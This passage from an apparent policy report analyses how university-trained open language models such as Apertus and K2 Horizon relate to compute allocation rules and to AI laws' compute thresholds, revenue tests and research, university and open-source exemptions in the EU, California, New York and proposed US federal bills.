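The centre came closer to questions about the model's behaviour during post-training, when it hosted the web application in which volunteers labelled example answers and supplied the computing power to filter the full dataset. But the filtering followed what Coles and colleagues call "user-defined safety and quality goals", and the Apertus team, not the centre, decided what counted as safe.

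### The university's own reviewers

Universities have bodies that review their researchers' work, whichever computer the researchers use. In the United States, the main ones are ethics boards for research on people, biosafety committees and export-control offices. An ordinary language-model project can often go ahead without a full review by any of the three.

Ethics boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It applies when researchers interact with people to collect data about them, or use private information that could identify them. Text from public web pages normally falls outside it. A project can fall under the rule if it uses identifiable patient records or private chat logs, or tests how people respond to the finished model. If volunteers label data, coverage depends on whether the researchers are studying the volunteers or only using their judgements about text.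 Under the rule, a board reviewing a project should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which would generally include misuse of a published model by strangers.

Biosafety committees mainly oversee laboratory work with genetic material and hazardous organisms. Training a model on gene sequences involves only data, so it doesn't usually require the committees' approval, though later making and testing the model's designs in a laboratory may. A 2024 federal policy on dangerous biological research did recommend oversight of some computer models that could help design harmful agents. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace that policy.

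Export-control offices are more likely to get involved, though usually because of a project's people or data. They step in when a team wants to use controlled technical data, give foreign colleagues access to it or work with an organisation under sanctions. Their role tends to be smaller when a team plans to release everything openly, because US export rules largely exempt published software and the results of fundamental research. On TACC's machines, controlled data must stay on authorised systems, and only authorised staff and project members may see it.

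If a US university ran a project like Apertus, which uses public text and publishes openly, the project would face little review beyond checks on its partners and data. A medical model that uses identifiable hospital records would need data safeguards and either ethics review or a formal exemption. A protein-design project might not need biosafety approval until laboratory work begins.

Stanford ties review to research funding instead. Since 2020, its Ethics and Society Review has required applicants for certain internal research grants to describe the harm their work could do to society and how they would reduce it. The university releases the money only after that review. The process covers consequences that an ordinary ethics board leaves out, but a team with other funding and its own allocation of computer time does not have to go through it.

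### NAIRR's next stage and CalCompute

NAIRR is becoming permanent. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, announced on 1 September that NSF had awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with TACC. By then, the NAIRR pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources.

The new center will coordinate resource providers, build a single national portal, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the long-term service. NSF also expects it to collect suggestions from researchers. Its listed duties do not include reviewing the models that NAIRR projects produce.

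The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a firmer legal basis by establishing the programme in law. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) records that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the House bill in March 2025. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 to send an amended version to the full House, which had not acted on it by early September. The operations center does not depend on the bill, because NSF is paying for it through a separate award.

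California is planning a public cloud called CalCompute. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design it, if possible within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it. CalCompute is still a proposal, so it has no working allocation rules to compare with the others.

### Does anyone assess the model's hazards?

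ACCESS, the NAIRR pilot and the Kempner Institute do not require anyone to assess how a model could be misused, either before they grant computing time or before the team publishes the weights. Reviewers could raise misuse themselves, and a centre could refuse a plainly unethical project, but the criteria don't require them to consider it. The main criteria for EuroHPC's research routes don't mention misuse either, and AIRR's general guidance covers only eligibility and the size of grants. Both EuroHPC and AIRR set further conditions in separate documents for each route, so applicants may face questions that the main criteria and general guidance leave out.

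Safety is one of NAIRR's research subjects. Dillon (2024) says the pilot's first call sought projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The current focus areas still include interpretability, security and trust. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, offers the pilot's managers expertise in risk management and testing. This may help researchers who want to study safety, but it doesn't oblige a team building a chemistry model, for example, to check whether the model gives useful advice on making poisons.

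The task force that designed NAIRR had wanted a broader review. Its 2023 final report recommended an ethics advisory board and criteria for judging proposed research on grounds of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. None of the pilot's six criteria covers these subjects.

There are practical reasons for leaving hazards out. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a three-page plan gives little idea of what the model will be able to do. The experts on the ACCESS panel come from computational science and engineering and may know little about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Assessing the model after training and before publication would avoid the first problem, but the computer's owner usually has no formal role at that point.

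The conditions for using shared research computers favour publication. NAIRR projects must share their results openly, and ACCESS doesn't support confidential work. Kempner has the most specific rules. When a large reserved project has results ready to share, the team must distribute the weights, code and data through the institute's own channels. A team needs approval before using the cluster if it cannot release all its data, but publishing everything requires no separate approval.

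## Compute thresholds in law and where university models fall

The owner of a shared computer usually has no duty to ask how people could misuse a finished model. AI laws can place that duty on the model's developer. The EU and three US states decide which developers have it mainly by training compute, with thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Most of the institutional models described earlier are above 10^23 FLOP. None is above 10^25 on the standard estimates, but a few come close.

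| Rule | Training compute | Other tests | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 (indicative) | Produces text or speech, or turns text into images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, systemic-risk model | Above 10^25 (presumption) | None | Also notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same |
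| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Aimed at large developers | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Aimed at large developers | Similar, with third-party audits | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | Two higher tiers, set by revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; audits in the higher tiers | Federal bill |
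| Anthropic's draft bill | Reportedly above 10^25 | Revenue or AI spending in the policy paper behind it | Independent evaluation | Leaked draft, under revision |
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

### The two European thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition is hard to apply before anyone has tested the model, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a compute threshold. A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

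The guidelines associate this figure with a model of one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the standard formula, such a model would need almost 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23, more than the Apertus team used. The figure is only indicative, so the definition can exclude a model above it that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and include an unusually versatile model below it.

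The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A fully open project produces much of this anyway, and open-source models are exempt from some of it.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to Erben and colleagues, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

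The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model passes the threshold, or once it is clear that it will. The developer can argue in the same notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results or number of users. A university that stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate its model.

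The Act is unclear about when a developer knows that a run will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose the point when the developer commits resources to pretraining. For a university team using a national supercomputer, that would be roughly when the centre grants the allocation. By then the team has chosen the number of parameters and tokens, which is all the formula requires. The team, not the centre, would still have the duty to notify.

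The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main Apertus run would have cost less than €15 million at cloud prices.

A developer outside the EU has the same duties if it places a model on the EU market, so it makes little difference that Apertus is Swiss. The release date matters more, because developers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Lucie 7B but not to Apertus, which was released a month after the cutoff.

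### The American threshold of 10^26

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American compute thresholds. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. The order also covered owners of computing clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 FLOP/s. Alps has roughly 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about a ninth of that threshold.

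President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later the Arc Institute, a non-profit, and its university partners published Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. They trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which takes about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. That is 22 times the order's threshold for biological models and about 2% of its general threshold of 10^26. None of the state laws that followed sets a lower threshold for biological models.

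California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the 10^26 figure. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must also be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a model trained only on DNA might not qualify, whatever its size. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to. Someone who intends to use that much compute is covered from the start of the run.

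Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of SB 53's obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers. Every frontier developer, however, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* lists the transparency report's contents, which include the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A university could write most of this in an afternoon, since a typical download page for an open model already contains it.

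Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, a set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must describe their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also summarize for the state any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

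California's legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) records that they raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same compute threshold as California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois's law, SB 315, brought back the kind of audit California dropped. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that SB 315 requires third parties to check whether companies comply with their own safety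 policies, and applies only to the very largest developers.

SB 53 treats a model as deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it. Posting weights for download fits that definition, so a university with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations would need its transparency report ready by the day of release.

### Revenue and spending tests

A threshold based only on compute applies equally to a university and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars if their models are the same size. Several American rules therefore also test the developer's wealth, and the details of those tests matter a good deal for universities.

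The most developed federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also sponsored the CREATE AI Act, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The compute threshold is misprinted in the introduced text and reads as ten times 26, or 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure of 10^26.

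The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

- Any frontier developer publishes a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also publishes a safety framework, registers with the Commerce Department and pays for an independent audit every year. This tier starts at more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending, both over the previous 36 months.
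- A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, also has a licensed outside organisation assess its risk controls continuously.

A university that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would be a frontier developer under this bill. It would probably pass the revenue test for the large tier, since $50 million over three years is a small sum for a research university. It would then reach that tier only if it also met the $1 billion threshold for AI spending.

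At 30% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million GPU hours on H100-class chips. At €2 an hour, that costs around €190 million, well short of the spending test. But the bill counts all spending on AI development, including evaluation, security and the experiments before the final run. If 82% of the effort went into exploration, as in Ai2's high estimate, the total would be just over €1 billion, enough to put the university in the large tier.

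A university's spending total under the bill depends largely on who pays for the compute. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", and a team with an allocation on a national supercomputer doesn't normally pay for its hours. If two universities trained identical models, one on rented GPUs and one on a public machine, only the first might come near $1 billion in counted spending.

SB 53 uses revenue rather than spending to decide which frontier developers are large. A developer qualifies if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue, from any source, in the previous calendar year. Major research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and, often, hospitals. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill defines gross revenue, so it is unclear whether grants and donations count. If they do, a large university with a model above 10^26 would have the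 same duties in California as a leading AI company, while a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little would not. SB 53's definitions also leave open whether a public university is a "person" that the law can cover.

The FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on frontier developers in the areas it regulates. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. If the bill passed, a university in the upper tier under California law could move to the lowest federal tier.

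Even the lowest tier would bring obligations that matter on a shared machine. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, but the federal bill has no such condition. If a mistake in file permissions let another cluster user open an unpublished checkpoint of a frontier model, the university might have to report it even if nobody was harmed. Violations of the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

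The Commerce Secretary could also order any frontier developer to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop a training run on a university's cluster, but it would achieve much less after the weights were public.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal from the company that makes the Claude models, would instead cover developers that built models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Tuition fees and hospital income would not count as AI revenue, so a university would have to reach the spending threshold, which is on the scale of a large AI company's budget.

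The Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes this reasoning further and argues that the main trigger should be a characteristic of the organisation, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or computing, rather than of any single model. Under that approach, a university could train well past 10^26 FLOP on donated machines without coming under the rules. An advantage is that a centre or university would know whether the rules applied to it without estimating FLOP.

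### What goes into the count

Whether a model passes a threshold can depend on which computation the developer counts. A recital to the AI Act includes computation for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, unless a specific exclusion applies. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications by the developer, but neither mentions synthetic data.

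Fine-tuning has added little to the training compute of most university models so far. In *EngGPT2*, the stages after pretraining took about 7% of the GPU hours but contributed about 3% of the FLOP, because the chips were less busy. Utilisation fell from 21% in pretraining to 8% in mid-training. These stages can account for a much larger share of compute in models with heavy reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many answers during training.

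Counting failed experiments would change the total far more. Trial runs whose weights the team discards never update the deployed model, so they fall outside the count that Erben and colleagues recommend. If the Apertus team had done as much exploratory work as in Ai2's high case and had to include all of it, the total would have been about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.7 × 10^24, putting Apertus at almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. A rule that counted experiments would also penalise careful testing.

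The steps that K2 Horizon's engineers discarded when they restarted training did not affect the final weights, so the same principle excludes them. An estimate from GPU hours includes them unless someone subtracts them.

Synthetic data can be expensive to generate, even though producing a token takes only the forward pass (two operations per active parameter). If a model the size of Qwen3-32B had generated all of K2 Horizon's roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, the cost would have been

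2 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

This estimate leaves out the compute used to process prompts and to generate text that the team later rejected, but smaller generators would have used less. It is about a quarter of the short formula's estimate for training the family's flagship model. Adding it would still leave the flagship well below 10^25.

The smallest model in the family is more sensitive to whether the compute used to generate training data counts. K2 Horizon 0.9B took about 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a third of the 10^23 threshold. If a fifth of its 5.6 trillion training tokens had been generated by a 32-billion-parameter model, including that compute would bring the total to about 10^23. The AI Act doesn't specify how to divide the compute used to generate one dataset among six models that use it. In this example, counting all of it toward each model would put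 even the smallest one over the threshold.

### When a university modifies someone else's model

Few universities pretrain large models, but many fine-tune them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The team's duties then cover only its changes.

In the Thomson project, Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London retrained a Chinese model made by Alibaba. The final run cost under $450,000, which would have bought at most about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP at $2 per GPU hour and 30% utilisation on H100-class chips. The original model has 17 billion active parameters, and *EngGPT2* reports that the earlier Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used the same number of tokens for this model, the original run took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of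 that is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the upper estimate for the final retraining run.

The answer could change if the original developer disclosed nothing and the modifier could not know or estimate the original compute. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, and the Thomson run would have exceeded that about seven times over. A university can therefore avoid some legal duties if the original developer documents its compute well.

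American law raises a similar problem for anyone who fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add fine-tuning to the compute of the original run, so the modified model is still a frontier model. SB 53 solves this by defining a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, which excludes a laboratory that used a few hundred GPU hours to fine-tune somebody else's model. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. This wording is looser, but it most likely excludes such a laboratory too.

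When developers train their own model further, the added compute counts toward the model's total. Under the Commission's guidelines, later development by the same provider is part of the same model's life cycle, and the American texts also add later stages to the original run. The compute for Apertus 1.5's extra pretraining is therefore added to the compute used to train the first version on 15 trillion tokens.

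### Where the models fall

The table compares the estimates given earlier with the two European thresholds. The higher figure in each range includes the compute used for attention over the full length of every training passage.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^23? | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, version 1.5 | About 8.3 × 10^24 | Yes | 83% |
| K2-V2 | 6.3–8.3 × 10^24 | Yes | 63–83% |
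| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | Yes | 67% |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes | 46% |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 2.4–4.2 × 10^24 | Yes | 24–42% |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 9.9 × 10^23 | Yes | 10% |
| Apertus 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | 7% |
| Lucie 7B | 9.7 × 10^22 | Just below | 1% |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | No | 0.6% |
| K2 Horizon 0.9B | 3.0 × 10^22 | No | 0.3% |

Apertus 70B's training compute is below the systemic-risk threshold by a factor of about 1.5, or 1.6 if the estimate excludes attention. K2 Horizon's flagship is below it by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2. The American threshold, 10^26, is ten times higher, so each of these factors is ten times as large there.

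The Commission's 30% margin could take Apertus 1.5 and, on its higher estimate, K2-V2 over 10^25 FLOP. A cautious developer of either model would keep a detailed operation count and be ready to show it. The next generation could cross the threshold even without that margin. Training a 70-billion-parameter model like Apertus on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would take about 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP.

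Two small European models are close to the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. One of them, Lucie 7B, is 3% below it by the short formula, which leaves out attention. Including attention raised the Apertus estimate by about 7%, and the same increase would put Lucie above the threshold.

EngGPT2, from the Italian company Engineering Group, is further away, at a little over half the threshold. Its developers nevertheless state that it is a general-purpose model under the AI Act, and that the systemic-risk duties don't apply because 5.7 × 10^22 is far below 10^25. The Act's wording supports the general-purpose classification better than the indicative number does. EngGPT2 converses in Italian and English, writes code, solves mathematical problems and calls software tools, which is a wide range of distinct tasks by any ordinary reading. The classification also carries little legal risk. If it is wrong,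 the developers will have written some unnecessary documentation, whereas a developer that wrongly relied on the number could be in breach.

### How long a public machine would need

National centres can reach the European systemic-risk threshold with the machines they already have. At 30% utilisation, the 10,752 GPUs in the main section of Alps together perform

10,752 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 3.2 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s.

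At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about five weeks and 10^26 almost exactly a year. The table applies the same assumptions to other public machines. JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Alps.

| Machine | H100-class GPUs | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 4 hours | 16 days | 5 months |
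| Alps | 10,752 | 9 hours | 36 days | 1 year |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 17 hours | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| Jean Zay | 1,456 | 3 days | 9 months | 7 years |
| Vista | 608 | 6 days | 21 months | 18 years |

These times assume that one project has the whole machine without interruption, which no centre would normally allow. A team with 4,096 GPUs, the most Apertus had, would need about three months to reach 10^25 and more than two and a half years to reach 10^26. A university project could realistically pass the first threshold during one large allocation, but passing the second would require a national decision to give it most of a leading machine for months.

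Unless the thresholds are raised, these times will fall as centres buy newer chips and train in lower precision.

### The dispute over 10^25

Lawmakers settled on the EU's compute threshold in 2023, when few models had reached it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between adapting the rules to the technology and keeping them predictable for developers.

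The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new act of parliament. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. On that view, the Commission should raise the figure as training runs grow, because a threshold that covers tens of models no longer identifies the leaders. The argument for keeping the current figure is that training methods have improved, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do more today than one could in 2023. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds are poorly suited to tracking a fixed level of ability.

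If the Commission raises the figure to 10^26, a university team could use almost 15 times as much compute as Apertus 70B before the presumption applies. If the figure stays at 10^25, public institutions may soon have to notify the Commission of models far smaller than those of the leading companies.

A similar argument began in Washington in October 2026, after *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to its compute threshold, arguing that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he returned to the subject on 30 November. Leading models now use around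 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and Sacks thinks fixed compliance costs would burden small companies and independent developers most.

The strength of that objection depends on whether the draft includes revenue and spending tests. Anthropic's June 2026 framework does, and they would exclude almost every start-up and university, so a university could pass 10^25 FLOP without being covered. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". If the draft omits the tests, the doubled version of Apertus would be subject to a federal safety law written with companies like Anthropic in mind.

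Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though the draft has a lower compute threshold. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Cimino has said that Anthropic will revise the language on overriding state laws.

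### Who can change the American figures

The American texts differ on who may change a threshold and in which direction. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The review clause, also on Counsel Stack, requires the department to advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the aim of each definition. The definition of a large frontier developer is meant to cover "well-resourced frontier developers", so the department has reason to ask whether total revenue is the right measure for a university. It must consider the views of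 academics and the open-source community, but only the legislature can change the law.

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would review the compute, revenue and spending figures at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The review criteria include progress in algorithms and hardware, which could equally justify a reduction if smaller models became dangerous, but Congress would have to pass another law to make one. A university's planned run below 10^26 would therefore stay outside the bill's duties unless Congress intervened.

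Anthropic's framework instead recommends reviewing the FLOP threshold at least once a year, with the option to raise or lower it. Anthropic also expects the compute needed to train a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a capability test may eventually have to replace the threshold. A university would then have to test its model to determine its legal position, rather than working it out from the training plan.

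## Exemptions for research, universities and open-source release

Several laws exempt some developers whatever the size of the training run, so a model's legal position doesn't depend on thresholds alone. There are three separate grounds for exemption: doing research, being a university, and releasing the model openly. A university team that gives away its research model may be less protected than it thinks, because none of the laws in the table offers all three exemptions.

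| Law | Research | University status | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded before release, and sometimes after | No exemption | Relief from some duties, below systemic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only as part of the university exemption | Accredited New York institutions, for academic research | No exemption |
| California, SB 53 | No exemption | No exemption, but public universities may fall outside the law | No exemption |
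| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption, and releasing weights can require a new report |
| US export controls | Results of fundamental research | No exemption | Published technology and software |

### Research under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts research in two ways. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and applies equally to companies and universities. Other EU law still applies, so a team that trains on personal data must follow data-protection rules from the start.

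Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU by any route, including a download or an online interface. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights. A university that used an unpublished model to rank applicants for admission would probably have placed it on the market.

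It is less clear whether a university can publish a model and stay within the first exclusion. Under the Act, a developer makes a model available by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, and a university could argue that posting weights for other scientists is not a commercial activity. One of the Act's recitals supports this view by exempting people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes from the duties for general-purpose models, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily.

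That argument is weak for a model like Apertus. Its licence allows commercial use, and a cantonal government and a news outlet already use it for everyday work, so it is hard to argue that research is its "sole purpose". The Apertus team also doesn't seem to rely on the exclusion, since its download page includes an EU training-data summary. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively.

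### Open-source relief in the EU

The relief for open-source models is easier to apply. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission sets conditions in three areas:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.
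- The developer must not monetise the model.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public.

The list does not include training data or code, so an open-weight model with a permissive licence can qualify without them. A fully open project such as K2 Horizon gets no extra relief for publishing 21.6 terabytes of data.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use is not a free and open-source licence. A university that chose one to keep its project academic would lose the open-source exemption, and the research exclusion might not apply either.

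Even if a model meets every condition, its developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting opt-outs by copyright owners. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content.

Copyright law has its own research exception, which lets research organisations mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, even if the owner has opted out. Companies have to respect the opt-out. Nobody has settled how far a university can rely on this exception for a model it then releases for commercial use. The Apertus team avoided the question by respecting website owners' opt-outs.

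The Commission's template for the training summary, published in July 2025, covers the main datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains and any synthetic data. An outsider could compile much of the pretraining part of K2 Horizon's summary from the published files. The institute would have to describe the mid-training and post-training data, which it hasn't published.

A model that carries systemic risk loses all the open-source exemptions. If Apertus passed 10^25 FLOP, its Swiss developers would have to write the documentation they can now skip and appoint an EU representative, in addition to the testing and reporting required for systemic-risk models. They could argue that Apertus doesn't match the most advanced models, and they would have a good case, since one of the project's leaders says it isn't meant to compete with them. But the duties would end only when the Commission informed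 them that it accepted the argument. If it refused, the duties would apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

### Changing someone else's model

A university that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule never applies to the original developer (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

If the earlier guess of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP is right, the continued pretraining of Apertus 1.5 took about 24% as much compute as the original model. Another university doing the same work would have stayed below the one-third threshold and had no provider duties, but the Apertus team has to add this compute to the original model's total.

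If the original model's training compute is unknown, the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10^23 FLOP. If the original model carries systemic risk, Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* gives the limit as a third of 10^25 FLOP. The table converts these limits into GPU hours on H100-class chips at 30% utilisation.

| Original model | A third of its compute (FLOP) | GPU hours |
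|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 million |
| Apertus 8B | 2.4 × 10^23 | 220,000 |
| EngGPT2 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 18,000 |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 million |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 31,000 |

Because the rule is a ratio, it is easiest to exceed with a small model. A company could become the provider of a modified EngGPT2 with a single UK Rapid Access grant of 20,000 hours, while the same grant would be about 1% of the limit for Apertus 70B. Whether a modification exceeds the limit has little to do with how dangerous it is, because removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute than teaching it a new language.

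Exceeding the limit has modest consequences because the modifier's duties cover only its changes. A modifier that publishes its version under a suitable licence should also be able to claim the open-source exemption.

### New York exempts its own universities

New York's law, unlike California's, has an explicit exemption for universities. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" they are engaging in academic research on AI models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

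The earlier version, also published by the New York State Senate, protected universities more narrowly, excluding them only from the "large developer" category and, again, only to the extent that they were doing academic research. That category then depended on spending more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, which few universities would do. The amendments replaced the spending test with $500 million in annual revenue, which many research universities exceed. Without an exemption, such a university would have become a large developer with just one frontier model.

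The words "to the extent" limit the exemption to some of a university's activities. If a university trained a model using more than 10^26 operations for a research project and later licensed it to a bank, the exemption would cover the training but probably not the licensing. The Empire AI Consortium, which provides shared computing to research institutions in New York, has a separate exemption without that condition.

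The rule is odder still because the exemption depends on a university's location. Columbia could rely on it for its research, but Stanford could not, because it isn't in New York State. Yet the law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and an open-weight model could be operating there within minutes of its release.

The law's definition of "person" also appears to leave out government bodies, since it lists various businesses and associations and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". That would probably exclude the State University of New York and the University of California even without the academic exemption. Neither exclusion applies to a private university outside New York. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. If its revenue exceeded $500 million,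 it would also need a safety framework and could face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

### California leaves "person" undefined

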